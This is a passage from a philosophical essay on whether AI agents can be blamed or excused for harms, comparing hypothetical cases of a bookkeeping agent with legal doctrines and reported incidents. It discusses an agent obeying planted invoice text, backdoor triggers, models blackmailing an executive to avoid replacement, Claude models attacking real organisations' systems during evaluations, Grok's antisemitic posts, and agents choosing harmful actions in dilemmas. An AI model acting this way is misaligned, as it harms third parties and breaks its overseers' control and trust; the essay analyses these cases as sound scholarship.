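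In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) tests language models against closely related conditions from a book by List and Philip Pettit. She allows that a model may be able to represent complex moral judgments, but doubts that this gives it control over its choices. To have control, it must be able to act on a judgment that one action is better than another. The agent in D might say, if asked, that clients should approve every payment, but it has control only if that judgment can affect what it pays.

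Semler's thesis adds a stage between having no moral agency and being accountable. She thinks an agent can act wrongly if it acts intentionally and has moral concepts, but is accountable only if it also understands and responds to moral reasons. Lennie, in the novel *Of Mice and Men*, kills without meaning to and has some sense that he has done wrong. Semler thinks his acts are wrong but he is not responsible for them. She holds that an AI system could in principle become either kind of agent. The systems she examined were neither, because they lacked the mental states that intentional action requires. When people say a malfunctioning computer did the wrong thing, they mean it failed to perform its function.

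List and Semler therefore agreed with the defenders of exemption that the systems of their time were exempt. But they based this conclusion on what those systems could do, so it has to be checked again for each new system. Véliz would exempt machines for as long as they feel nothing, however capable they become.

### The responsibility gap

If the bookkeeping agent is exempt, the blame falls on people or on nobody. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is to blame. In a passage that List quotes, he says that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so cannot rightly be held responsible for it. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

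List thinks that machines might one day be responsible, but warns against blaming them just to fill the gap in human responsibility. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which few people bear any responsibility, yet the hurricane is not to blame.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes that the gap exists, using the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel, and injures a cyclist. She could neither predict the seizure nor control the car during it. But unlike the driver whose seizure came without warning, she knew of the risk and chose to drive, so she is responsible. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeping firm could not have predicted this particular transfer, but an unapproved payment is an obvious risk of letting software pay the bills.

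The reply covers only the kinds of harm that people foresaw or should have foreseen, and the chapter accepts that a gap may remain for other kinds. History A is a borderline case. A small bookkeeping firm may have had no reason to know that a line of faint text in an invoice could take over its agent, but the agent's developer would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

### Attributability without blame

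A system that nobody can properly blame may still have lasting dispositions that some of its failures express. In "Artificial Moral Responsibility" (2021), Daniel Tigard used recent theories of responsibility to defend a related idea, that people could hold machines responsible in a limited sense. Semler also suggests, in a note, that attributability might apply to agents that can act wrongly but are not accountable.

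Watson's notion of attributability concerned a person's values. A thinner notion would require only that the failure express a standing disposition of the system. The transfer in D clearly meets this requirement. Whether the transfer in B meets it depends on which set of weights counts as the system. In C, the agent might well have asked for approval if it had known the money was real, so the transfer shows little about how it treats real money, though it does show that the agent relies on its instructions.

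In A, the agent may have made the transfer because it tends to follow instructions wherever they appear, a tendency it had before anyone planted the text. Finding the text is a reason to attribute the transfer to the agent trusting documents too readily rather than to carelessness about approval. The failure is still attributable to the agent, but the firm now has a different fault to deal with.

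This affects what the firm should do. In D it has reason to distrust the agent's letters and filing as well as its payments, and to have the developer retrain it or else withdraw it. In A it has reason to distrust anything the agent does after reading an outside document, and it might take away the payment tool until the developer has dealt with the problem. Both responses depend on what the agent is likely to do next, not on what it deserves, so an excuse would not rule them out. The handbook chapter makes a similar point about prevention, which does not require punishment if a programmer can repair a system so that it does not repeat a mistake.

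Engineers treat a defective bridge in much the same way. If its bolts are weak, they close it, strengthen it and inspect others of the same design, and nobody thinks the bridge is responsible. In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2023) defends taking Strawson's objective attitude towards AI systems for attributability as well as answerability and accountability. Given her view of answerability, Smith would probably also call the thinner notion fault-finding.

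An engineer can describe the bridge's fault by talking about bolts and loads, but to describe the agent's fault in D, she has to mention clients, their approval, and the agent's failure to give that approval any weight. That makes the fault sound like a human vice such as carelessness. This description might only be a convenient way to predict what the agent will do, but it would be more than that if the agent could respond to criticism. If the firm explained why approval matters for payments, and the agent then started to seek approval for letters and files too, although nobody had mentioned them, that would be some reason to call it responsible in a limited sense. If the agent changes only when engineers retrain it, calling it responsible adds nothing to calling it faulty.

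The result could easily fall between these two. An agent with fixed weights might seek approval for the rest of the session but stop the next morning, unless somebody had added the explanation to its standing instructions. It would have responded to the criticism, but the firm would have to make sure the change lasted.

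## Loss of control and causes in the input

Suppose the bookkeeping agent could be responsible for the payments it makes. The developer can then offer the planted text in A as a real excuse, most naturally by saying that the agent lost control of what it was doing. Philosophers and judges have long considered when this excuse succeeds for people.

### Force

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that compulsion or ignorance can make an act involuntary. His test for compulsion is strict. The origin of the movement must lie outside the person, and he must contribute nothing to it, as when a wind carries him off. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm does not meet the test because he moves his own arms, even though he would never do it in calm weather.

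Aristotle rejected the idea that attractive things also force people from outside. If they did, he argued, every act would be forced, since people do everything for the sake of something pleasant or noble. In the translation printed in *The Complete Aristotle*, he calls it absurd to blame the attractions and not oneself "as being easily caught by such attractions". He also noticed that people who make this excuse for their bad acts still take credit for their good ones.

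The agent in A does not meet Aristotle's test either. It read the planted line, worked out how much to pay and to whom, and issued the command. This holds whether "the system" means the weights alone or the weights together with the firm's instructions, because both contributed. If the attacker had instead stolen the firm's password and sent the money himself, the agent would have contributed nothing, even if the bank record named it as the payer.

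Aristotle's remark about credit also applies to a developer who blames an input for this transfer but credits the agent for its correct payments.

### Automatism

English criminal law has a defence of automatism for people who had no voluntary control over their movements. The best-known definition comes from Lord Denning in *Bratty v Attorney General of Northern Ireland*, a murder appeal that the House of Lords decided in 1961. He described an involuntary act as one "done by the muscles without any control by the mind", such as a spasm or a reflex, and included acts by people who are not conscious of what they are doing, such as sleepwalkers.

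In *Criminal Liability* (2013), the Law Commission of England and Wales gives the example of a driver who swerves into a pedestrian because a swarm of bees has entered the car. It explains that loss of control is a defence only if it is total and not the driver's own fault.

The consciousness part of Lord Denning's definition is hard to apply to the bookkeeping agent. If the agent is never conscious, that part would cover everything it does, including its correct payments, and the developer would be back to arguing for an exemption. So the excuse has to depend on control. Filling in the payment details correctly does not prove the agent had control, since sleepwalkers can also do complicated things. Rerunning the case with the client's email disputing the bill would give better evidence. If the agent stops for the email, it has some control left, and partial control defeats the defence. As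 the history stands, nobody has shown a total loss of control, so the plea of automatism fails in A.

### Internal and external causes

Even when a defendant did lose all control, English courts ask whether the cause was external or internal. The court simply acquits if the cause was external, such as a blow to the head, but the law classes the condition as insanity if the cause was internal, meaning a malfunction of the person's own body. The verdict is then "not guilty by reason of insanity", and a Crown Court judge can order supervision or detention in hospital. According to the Law Commission, the judges who developed this rule were worried about recurrence, because an illness may well produce the same behaviour again, while a blow to the head is unlikely to be repeated.

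The rule gives strange results for people with diabetes. LawTeacher's *Distinguish between non insane and insane automatism* contrasts two cases. In *Quick* (1973), a man had taken insulin but eaten too little, and he committed an offence while his blood sugar was very low. The court treated the insulin as an external cause. In *Hennessy* (1989), a man's blood sugar was too high because he had failed to take his insulin. The court treated his diabetes as an internal cause, so he could not rely on automatism, and insanity was the only related defence left to him.

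*Quick* is also odd because the defendant's condition had both an external and an internal cause. The Law Commission lists insulin among the external causes of abnormal blood sugar and lack of food among the internal ones. Quick could plead automatism only because the court attributed his condition to the insulin.

Sleepwalking raises the same problem, since an interruption from outside may set off a disorder that the person already had. The Law Commission's *The defence of insanity* describes the case law as incoherent and contrary to common sense. Lord Justice Davis, in responding to the Commission, called the distinction between internal and external causes "illogical, little short of a disgrace". The Commission provisionally proposed to ask instead whether a recognised medical condition had left the defendant wholly unable to judge the situation rationally, to understand that the act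 was wrong, or to control his body. The Commission's *Insanity and Automatism* page reports that this work is paused.

In A, the planted text came from outside, so the rule would treat it as an external cause. If the agent had lost all control, the rule would clear the agent with no further conditions. That would defeat the rule's purpose. The firm can delete the invoice, but the agent will still trust documents, so the same thing could happen with the next invoice.

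A driver who swerves because of bees has a good excuse, partly because almost any driver would have swerved, so the accident reveals little about that driver. The developer of an AI agent can make a similar argument if almost any agent would have obeyed the line planted in its input. If most agents would have ignored the line, it is more like the noise that disturbs a sleepwalker, and the agent's own susceptibility explains much of what happened.

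### Drugged intentions

Many people who blame an outside cause kept control of their bodies and meant to do what they did, but would not have meant to without that cause. The leading English case on this is *Kingston*.

In 1992, a jury convicted Barry Kingston of indecently assaulting a 15-year-old boy. Kingston said that his co-defendant had secretly drugged him as part of a blackmail plot, and that he would not otherwise have acted as he did. The trial judge, quoted in the European Commission of Human Rights' *Kingston v. the United Kingdom* (1997), told the jurors to acquit Kingston if the drugs meant that he might not have intended the assault. The judge also told them that "a drugged intent is still an intent", so the drugs made no difference if they were sure that he did intend it.

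The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It reasoned that if someone had secretly drugged Kingston, and this led him to form an intention he would not otherwise have formed, he was not at fault. In 1994, the House of Lords unanimously disagreed. According to Tan's summary (1994, *Law Report*), Lord Mustill accepted that the Court of Appeal's view was instinctively attractive but found no such principle in English law. A defendant who had the state of mind that the offence requires can be guilty even if he was not morally at fault for having it.

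Lord Mustill also said that a new defence would fit badly with the existing rules. The claim was that the drug had weakened Kingston's resistance to his desire, not that it had created the desire. The law already refused to excuse people whose irresistible impulses came entirely from within, and they might be no more at fault for those impulses than Kingston was for being drugged. A judge could take the drugging into account when sentencing him.

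Not every legal system agrees. Fletcher reports in *Excuse* that American law recognises involuntary intoxication as an excuse. But he is describing intoxication severe enough to resemble insanity, so the excuse may not cover someone who has only lost his inhibitions.

If the agent in A intended to pay without approval, the Lords' reasoning would not excuse it, whoever planted the text. If it mistook the line for the firm's own authorisation, that mistake would be a different excuse. The developer might reply that the drug only released a desire Kingston already had, while the planted text gave the agent a new aim. This is a real difference, although the agent already tended to obey documents. But it does little to answer Lord Mustill's argument, because he rejected the general principle that people are excused when they are not to blame for the origin of their intention.

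The ruling is a weaker guide to moral blame, since Lord Mustill deliberately kept moral fault separate from criminal liability. One can agree that Kingston committed the crime and still think he deserved less blame than a man who did the same thing sober. Similarly, the transfer in A can be the agent's own intentional act, and the agent can still deserve less blame for it because of the planted text.

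### Earlier fault

A driver who gets too drunk to control the car is to blame because of an earlier choice, as is the driver who knew she had epilepsy. Aristotle mentions laws based on this idea in Book III, which Standard Ebooks publishes as *The Will*. They doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober. Fletcher gives the example of a hunger striker, who can hardly plead starvation as an excuse for stealing food.

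What counts as earlier fault depends on what the person could have expected. Ireland's Law Reform Commission discusses two English cases, *Bailey* and *Hardie*, which suggest that courts should treat a drug like alcohol if it is commonly known to make people aggressive or unpredictable. Someone who takes a drug without that reputation has a stronger defence.

In all of these examples, the person who was at fault earlier is the one who later does the harm, but in A they are different parties. The firm, not the agent, decided that the agent would read invoices from strangers and have access to the clients' money, and the developer decided to sell an agent that could be misled in this way. Their earlier fault may make them responsible for the loss, but it does not remove any excuse the agent may have.

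An agent could be at fault before it loses control. Suppose the firm had a filter that screened invoices for hidden instructions, and the agent switched it off to finish sooner. If the agent then obeyed one of those instructions, even a complete loss of control would be a poor excuse.

### Triggers, persuasion and plain requests

Developers may use "malicious input" for inputs that work in very different ways, and those differences matter when deciding whether an agent has an excuse. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which someone tampers with an agent's training so that it behaves normally until a trigger appears, perhaps in a document that a tool returns, and then does what the attacker chose. The trigger could be a phrase unrelated to the task. If the invoice contained such a phrase, it would set off the payment without giving the agent any reason,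 good or bad, to pay.

This is the closest an input comes to Morse's tap on the knee. The comparison is not exact because the agent still has to carry out a fairly complicated task, so a post-hypnotic suggestion may be a better match. But the agent would have a strong claim to be excused for that payment. The firm should still stop using the agent, because it still has the tampered weights.

An input can also persuade the agent. Suppose the invoice came with a forged note in which the client seemed to approve the payment. The agent might pay because it believed the note. Its judgment was working, but on bad evidence, so it did not lose control. Whether the agent has some other excuse depends on how convincing the forgery was and whether the agent should have checked the note.

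In other cases nobody tricks the agent. Suppose an employee asks the agent to move a client's money into his own account, openly says that the client has not agreed, and the agent does it. The request explains the transfer but does not excuse it, because the approval rule exists to prevent such transfers. A human bookkeeper who did the same for a colleague would share the blame, and the colleague's guilt would not reduce hers. A developer who says that the agent "received a malicious prompt" is telling the truth, but makes an open request sound like a hidden trigger.

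The planted line in A is an order, which doesn't exactly match any of these. It has a meaning, but it gives no evidence that the client approved. The firm could check how the line worked by rewording it. If every version with the same meaning has the same effect, the agent is probably responding to the meaning. If only the original characters work, the line is more like a trigger. The check is not conclusive, because a hypnotised person might also respond to a reworded command.

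If rewording makes no difference, the agent resembles a new employee who finds an unsigned note among the invoices telling her to pay at once and skip approval, and does so. Her employer would blame her, though less if the note looked as if it came from her manager. The agent has a somewhat better excuse, because it has only the markers in its text to go by and may find it harder than she would to tell a stranger's order from a genuine one. Its confusion about who gave the order partly excuses it, but is not a loss of control.

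### Grok's posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended the chatbot's replies that evening. The company later apologized and blamed a change to code upstream of the bot, which it described as "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025).

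Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Through experiments that included removing parts of the instructions, the company identified three that mattered: to be blunt and not worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to "ignore its core values" in some circumstances and to reinforce hateful views that users had already expressed.

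This is quite similar to Kingston's defence. Something that should not have been there lowered Grok's resistance, and without it Grok would have behaved acceptably. The three passages are requests for bluntness, engagement and a matching tone, and they do not mention Hitler or Jews or call for hatred. Whatever turned those requests into praise for Hitler must have come from the posts Grok was answering or from the model itself. If a drugged intent is still an intent, then the replies could still be Grok's own even if the instructions weakened its restraint.

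The experiments, as xAI described them, do not show that either. If the company kept the model the same and changed the instructions, it could learn that the instructions made a difference to this model, but not that the model made no difference. Testing that would require giving the same instructions and posts to other models. If the others stayed civil, it would be hard to maintain that the cause was independent of the model. If most produced similar posts, the instructions would be more like the bees.

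The company's earlier statements are hard to reconcile with the later one. On the day of the posts, xAI said that user feedback allowed it to "update the model", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). xAI said this before it had investigated, so it is weak evidence about the cause. The next day, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a tendency of the system, even if the instructions made it worse.

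Kingston's case differs from Grok's in a way that helps xAI. Kingston had a lasting desire that he normally controlled, but a language model can imitate almost anyone, so its ability to write like a Nazi does not mean that it has underlying Nazi leanings. The posts would be better evidence of a standing disposition if mild instructions regularly produced them, or if they appeared when nobody asked for them. Engadget reports that some of Grok's replies did appear without anyone asking for them, although the offending instructions were presumably still active.

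The cases also differ in a way that does not help xAI, because nobody played Penn's part here. Penn was a separate person with his own reasons for drugging Kingston, whereas the old instructions came from xAI's own code. The cause was inside Grok if "Grok" means what people on X were dealing with, a model together with its instructions. If it means only the weights, the cause was outside Grok but still inside xAI. The company apologised and did not claim to be blameless, but its explanation protects the reputation of the model, which it also sells for other uses, more than the evidence it gave justifies.

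The reasoning in *Kingston* defeats the defence that the posts were not Grok's own because they had an outside cause. It leaves open the more modest claim that the model would not have written them under its normal instructions. That claim may well be true, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to keep using the model.

### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

AI researchers classify harmful outputs by cause in their own ways. Chen and colleagues call any action by an agent that falls outside human ethical norms a "loss of control". The phrase means almost the opposite in the law of automatism, where it describes someone, such as a sleepwalker, who has lost control of herself. Chen and colleagues are concerned with people losing control of an agent, which may still have full control of its tools.

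They divide these failures into three categories. A scenario consists of a context, a request and a set of tools. The failure is misuse if any part of the scenario is malicious or somebody has deliberately compromised the agent. If the scenario is benign and nobody has compromised the agent, the failure is a malfunction when the agent is unreliable and misalignment when it is reliable. They trace misalignment to the agent's own preferences or values, and say that the other two typically have outside causes. They tested 21 agents in benign scenarios and found that misaligned behaviour was common.

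On this scheme, A is misuse and D is misalignment. C is probably a malfunction, since Chen and colleagues include in that category faults elsewhere in the system that the agent fails to notice. The categories were not designed to decide when a cause excuses the agent, and they do not work if used that way, with misalignment as the only category in which the failure is the agent's own.

Chen and colleagues' discussion of fine-tuning conflicts with their definition of misuse over B. They classify harmful behaviour that results from fine-tuning as misuse, including emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow material makes a model behave badly much more broadly. But their definition of misuse requires either a malicious scenario or a deliberately compromised agent, and the customer in B wanted faster bookkeeping and had no wish to corrupt anything. By that definition, B is misalignment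 if the agent is otherwise reliable.

Pressure causes a similar problem. Chen and colleagues list threats of shutdown and conflicting instructions among the motives for misalignment, and they say these come from the agent's surroundings. They call this category "intrinsic", but some of its causes are as external as the planted text in A.

The definition of misuse also requires only that something malicious was present, not that it made any difference. Suppose the agent from D, which always skips approval, opens the invoice from A, ignores the planted line, and pays as it usually would. This counts as misuse because the scenario contains malicious text, even though the agent would have made the same payment if the invoice had been clean.

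Finally, the scheme leaves out what the agent contributed. Suppose two agents read the same planted line. One pays, and the other reports the invoice to the firm. The unapproved payment is misuse, and the attacker is certainly to blame for it. But the attacker did the same thing to both agents, so his conduct cannot explain why only one of them paid.

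## False beliefs, pressure and causes in the deployment

Nobody attacked the agent in C, and it kept full control of what it did. The firm itself stated in the agent's instructions that the account was a test account. If the agent has an excuse, it is that it did not know it was moving real money.

### Ignorance of the facts

Aristotle holds that ignorance can excuse an act if it concerns the particulars, such as what one is doing, to whom, and with what, but not if it concerns whether the act is wrong. His examples of excusable ignorance include mistaking one's own son for an enemy and thinking a sharp spear has a button on its point.

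For Aristotle, a person who acts in ignorance acts against her will only if the ignorance is the reason for the act and she regrets it when she learns the truth. If she has no regrets, she acted neither willingly nor against her will. A drunk may not know what he is doing, but Aristotle attributes his conduct to the drink rather than to his ignorance. Lawmakers also punish people for ignorance itself when it comes from carelessness.

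The agent in C did not know a particular fact, so it meets the main condition. It is hard to say what regret would be for a model with fixed weights, but regret matters partly as evidence that knowing the truth would have made a difference. The firm can check this by rerunning the case with the statement corrected. If the agent still pays, its ignorance was real but did not affect the payment, and the same would be true of the agent from D if it had received the instructions from C.

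Even a good excuse of this kind applies only to what the agent did not know. The agent knew that the client had not approved the payment, and the firm's rule made no exception for test accounts. As far as the agent could tell, the firm might have been testing whether it would ask for approval. Its ignorance may excuse it for losing the client's £40,000, but it may still be criticized for breaking the rule.

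### When the agent should have known

People can be to blame for not knowing something. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) adapts a case from the philosopher Holly Smith (not the Smith who replied to Shoemaker). Anne, a lifeguard, pulls a drowning infant out of a pool and performs standard CPR. The infant dies, but would have lived if Anne had used the procedure for infants. She never learned it because she left her training early for a cigarette, knowing that she might miss something important. Smith calls leaving the training a "benighting act" and the failed rescue an "unwitting wrongful act".

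Everyone agrees that Anne is to blame for leaving. Liberals, in Goodrich's terminology, think she is not also to blame for the failed rescue. Conservatives think she is fully to blame for it, and moderates think she is to blame to some degree. Liberals argue that a person is to blame for an act only if a bad motive produced it, and at the pool Anne wanted to save the child. A moderate could reply that the bad motive behind the cigarette carried over to the rescue. The moderate would then have to explain why this distant motive counts when most of the motives in an act's history do not.

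Goodrich defends the moderates by arguing that the wrongness of an act can be enough to make the agent culpable unless the agent has an excuse. Good motives can supply the excuse, but whether they are good enough can depend on more than the wrongful act itself. Anne's good intentions at the pool therefore need not clear her completely. This approach is helpful for the bookkeeping agent, if it can be culpable at all, because nobody has to find a bad motive in its weights. Instead, the developer has to show that the agent's ignorance was enough to excuse it.

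In C, the firm wrote the false statement, so the agent did nothing comparable to leaving the training, and its only possible fault was failing to check. If the statement was all it had to go on, it relied on its employer's word, and its excuse is about as strong as an excuse of this kind can be. But suppose the bank had confirmed that an earlier payment from the same account had settled, and the client had written to ask where her money had gone. The agent could then have messaged the firm with almost no effort, and its excuse is weaker if it didn't.

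### What counts as believing it is a test

The excuse also requires that the agent believed the statement. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. If the agent wrote "this is only a test account" there, that is some evidence that it believed it. But people say things they do not believe, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its output.

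A better criterion for an excuse is whether the belief affected what the agent did. If evidence that the money was real would have stopped the agent, it was treating the situation as a test in the relevant sense. If the agent would have continued anyway, it was not acting from ignorance, regardless of what it wrote.

How confident an agent is in a belief also affects its responsibility for acting on it. A man who fires into a bush because he is nearly sure nobody is behind it knows there is a risk, and this is usually called recklessness. An agent that assigns a one in ten chance to its victims being real is in much the same position.

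### The misconfigured evaluations

A real case resembles C on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's machine. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access, and it set no limits on where they could look. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the internet connection open.

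Anthropic initially judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thought the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In a longer assessment later in the year, Anthropic (2026) withdrew part of this, concluding that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their stated beliefs. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. By then, its researchers had replayed the recorded sessions from chosen points, changed the evidence in front of the model, and counted how often it still went ahead.

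One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and attacked it anyway. When researchers interrupted copies of the session to ask, the model said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it had authorisation. Its mistake was about whether it had permission, which is still a particular fact.

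This mistaken belief seems to have made a difference. Further evidence that the company was real had no effect, but when the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate at which the model did anything to the company's site fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A firmer message from the operator stopped the activity entirely. The model therefore has some excuse, but it could easily have corrected its mistake. When the researchers asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted, even though it had been given no new information.

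Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case. It published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages. Early in the session, the model wrote that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. After that, it explained away almost all evidence that the systems were real. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described what it was seeing as real in about 1 per cent of its actions.

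The replays suggest that the model's stated belief had little effect on its actions. Just before the model committed to its plan, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45 per cent of the time, with or without the signs. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route. It therefore responded to certainty but not to likelihood, much as a reckless person does.

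The model's ignorance also grew during the session. Researchers paused copies of it at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might reached about 88 per cent shortly after the model committed to the plan, but was close to zero by the time it published. This looks like a benighting act and an unwitting wrongful act within a single session. A liberal about Anne could accept that the model no longer took the risk seriously when it published, and still blame it for committing to the plan earlier, when it did. The comparison depends on how reliable the answers are, though, and they varied with the framing of the question. The model was twice as likely to acknowledge harm when the researchers described the question as private. Anthropic also found signs of unspoken doubts in the model's activations, but regards this evidence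 as weak.

The third model, an internal research model, went further and tested whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. But when researchers replayed the session from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Stopping once is therefore poor evidence that it would reliably stop when it knew the internet was real.

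These models had some reason to believe they were in a simulation, since their developer had told them something false and a simulation built to test hackers is supposed to look real. A model whose training data ends before 2026 might also understandably find the date suspicious. But Mythos 5 went looking for money to pay for a phone number so that it could open an account, and few exercises would require that. It could also easily have allowed for its uncertainty by avoiding anything that would be an attack on strangers if it turned out not to be in a simulation. Anthropic's false statement seems a fair excuse for the early part of each session, but a worse one as the session went on.

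### Threats and hard choices

Deployments can put an agent under pressure as well as mislead it. Aristotle called acts like that of the captain in the storm "mixed", but thought them closer to voluntary acts, because the captain chooses at the time to throw his cargo overboard. Another of his examples is a tyrant who holds a man's parents and children and orders him to do something shameful. People sometimes pardon a man who gives in to more than human nature can bear, and sometimes praise him for what he endured. But Aristotle thought no threat could excuse certain acts, such as killing one's mother.

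The English law of duress is similar. The defendant must have acted because of a threat of death or serious injury. In *Graham* (1982), the Court of Appeal added the requirement that a sober person of reasonable firmness might have responded in the same way, and in *Howe* (1987) the House of Lords held that duress is no defence to murder. The reasonable person matters because a defendant who pleads duress is in effect arguing that the law should not demand more of them than it could demand of most people.

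The most obvious way to threaten an AI agent is to threaten to shut it down or replace it. Whether this could amount to duress depends on whether the agent has interests. If it has none, the threat is just more text that affects its output. If it does, replacement might be like death, or it might be like losing a job, and people don't excuse an employee who blackmails her manager to avoid being fired.

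*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reports experiments in which models had access to the email of an invented company. The models learned that an executive planned to replace them, or that the company's aims now conflicted with the goal the researchers had assigned, and many of them tried to blackmail him. When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, they did not. The comparison is good evidence that the pressure caused the blackmail, but pressure can cause an act without amounting to duress. Critics have objected that the setup was artificial, since the researchers placed damaging information about the executive where the models would find it and left them few other options.

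### Character and circumstances

Pressure may excuse more conduct than the law allows. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris drew on social psychology to argue that circumstances explain conduct better than character does, a view known as situationism. In one experiment they often cite, Darley and Batson (1973) sent theology students across a campus to give a talk, and each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who were late. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment on obedience, 26 of 40 people obeyed an experimenter's instructions to keep giving what they thought were electric shocks, up to the highest level.

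The large effect of a few minutes' delay does not by itself make it unfair to blame the students who walked past. Being late gave them a reason to hurry, although a poor one, and they could still have helped. Rachana Kamtekar (2004) replied to the situationists that they had treated character as a set of separate habits, each of which should appear in all circumstances. On the older view that she defends, character includes how a person reasons about competing demands. A student who decides that being punctual matters more than helping a man who may be ill reveals something about how he weighs such demands.

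Developers who say that the deployment made a model misbehave are making a situationist argument, and Kamtekar's reply to situationism works quite well against it. A tendency to break rules when a task becomes difficult still belongs to the model, even if it never shows on easy tasks. Situationism is more persuasive when nearly anyone would behave badly in the same situation, as nearly any driver would with bees in the car.

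### Agents in a dilemma

In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put ten language models into 16 invented dilemmas in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance, 25 times each. In half of the dilemmas the agent's continued operation was at stake, and in the other half the interests of someone it served were. At each step the agent chose from six actions, three of them harmful, while another model simulated its environment. The misalignment rate, which is the share of runs that ended with the agent choosing the most decisive harmful action, ranged from about 22 to 98 per cent and was above 65 per cent for eight of the ten models.

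The models behaved badly at a rate of 73 per cent when the agent's survival was at stake and 75 per cent when it was acting out of loyalty. Since they behaved just as badly when nobody was threatening them, it is harder to excuse them on grounds of duress.

Wang and colleagues then changed one feature at a time:

| Condition | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.3% |
| Surroundings firmly reject harmful steps | 64.1% |
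| Surroundings give only minor warnings | 98.7% |
| Instructions to follow rule-based ethics | 65.6% |
| Instructions to follow virtue ethics | 92.9% |
| Instructions to follow utilitarian ethics | 98.7% |
| Statement that the agent is liable | 57.6% |
| Statement that the user is liable | 76.9% |

The rate also rose, to 88.2 per cent, when only minor fines were at stake instead of lives or major losses. If pressure worked by overwhelming the agents, one would expect them to behave worst when the stakes were highest.

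The results on liability are the most interesting for responsibility. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more careful when they are personally liable and take more risks when others will bear the consequences. They may be reading too much into the figures, because a model does not pay damages and the statement about liability may only have signalled that the matter was serious. Still, a single sentence about who would answer for the outcome changed what the agents did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the dilemma had left them no choice. The utilitarian instructions raise a different problem, because an agent that does harm after its operator has told it to maximise overall benefit could say that it was following instructions, and the operator would share the blame.

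The artificiality objection is fairly strong for this study. The researchers' software rewrote each story until the conflict was sharp enough, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Half of the available actions were harmful, which is not true of ordinary jobs such as bookkeeping. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the dilemmas and simulated the environment, but it was also one of the models tested, and it had the highest rate of misbehavior. The comparisons between conditions are more useful than the rates, because the artificial features stayed the same while one thing changed.

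Anthropic's incidents involved a less dramatic kind of pressure, a task that the agent could neither finish nor leave. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried seven more times and broke into a stranger's machine along the way. The internal research model had also lost its target before it attacked anyone. When Anthropic replayed that session and told the model it could end the task without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of losing the target.

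This seems the best of the pleas about pressure. The developers had given these agents no way to stop a job that had become impossible, and an easy exit would probably have prevented the harm. But being unable to leave does not force anyone to attack strangers. In Wang and colleagues' study, many of the agents that had not settled on either course by the sixth round spent the later rounds on harmless steps that achieved nothing. The Claude models could have done the same until their time ran out.

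Newer models do better under this kind of pressure, though not perfectly. Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent. The lowest rate among the eight models tested was 12 per cent. These rates may be too high, because the software that ran the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and both newer models did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. But all eight models faced the same kind of impossible task, so the task cannot explain why one of them did so much worse than the rest.

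### The runs in which nothing happened

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under deliberately permissive conditions. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, with open internet access and without the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

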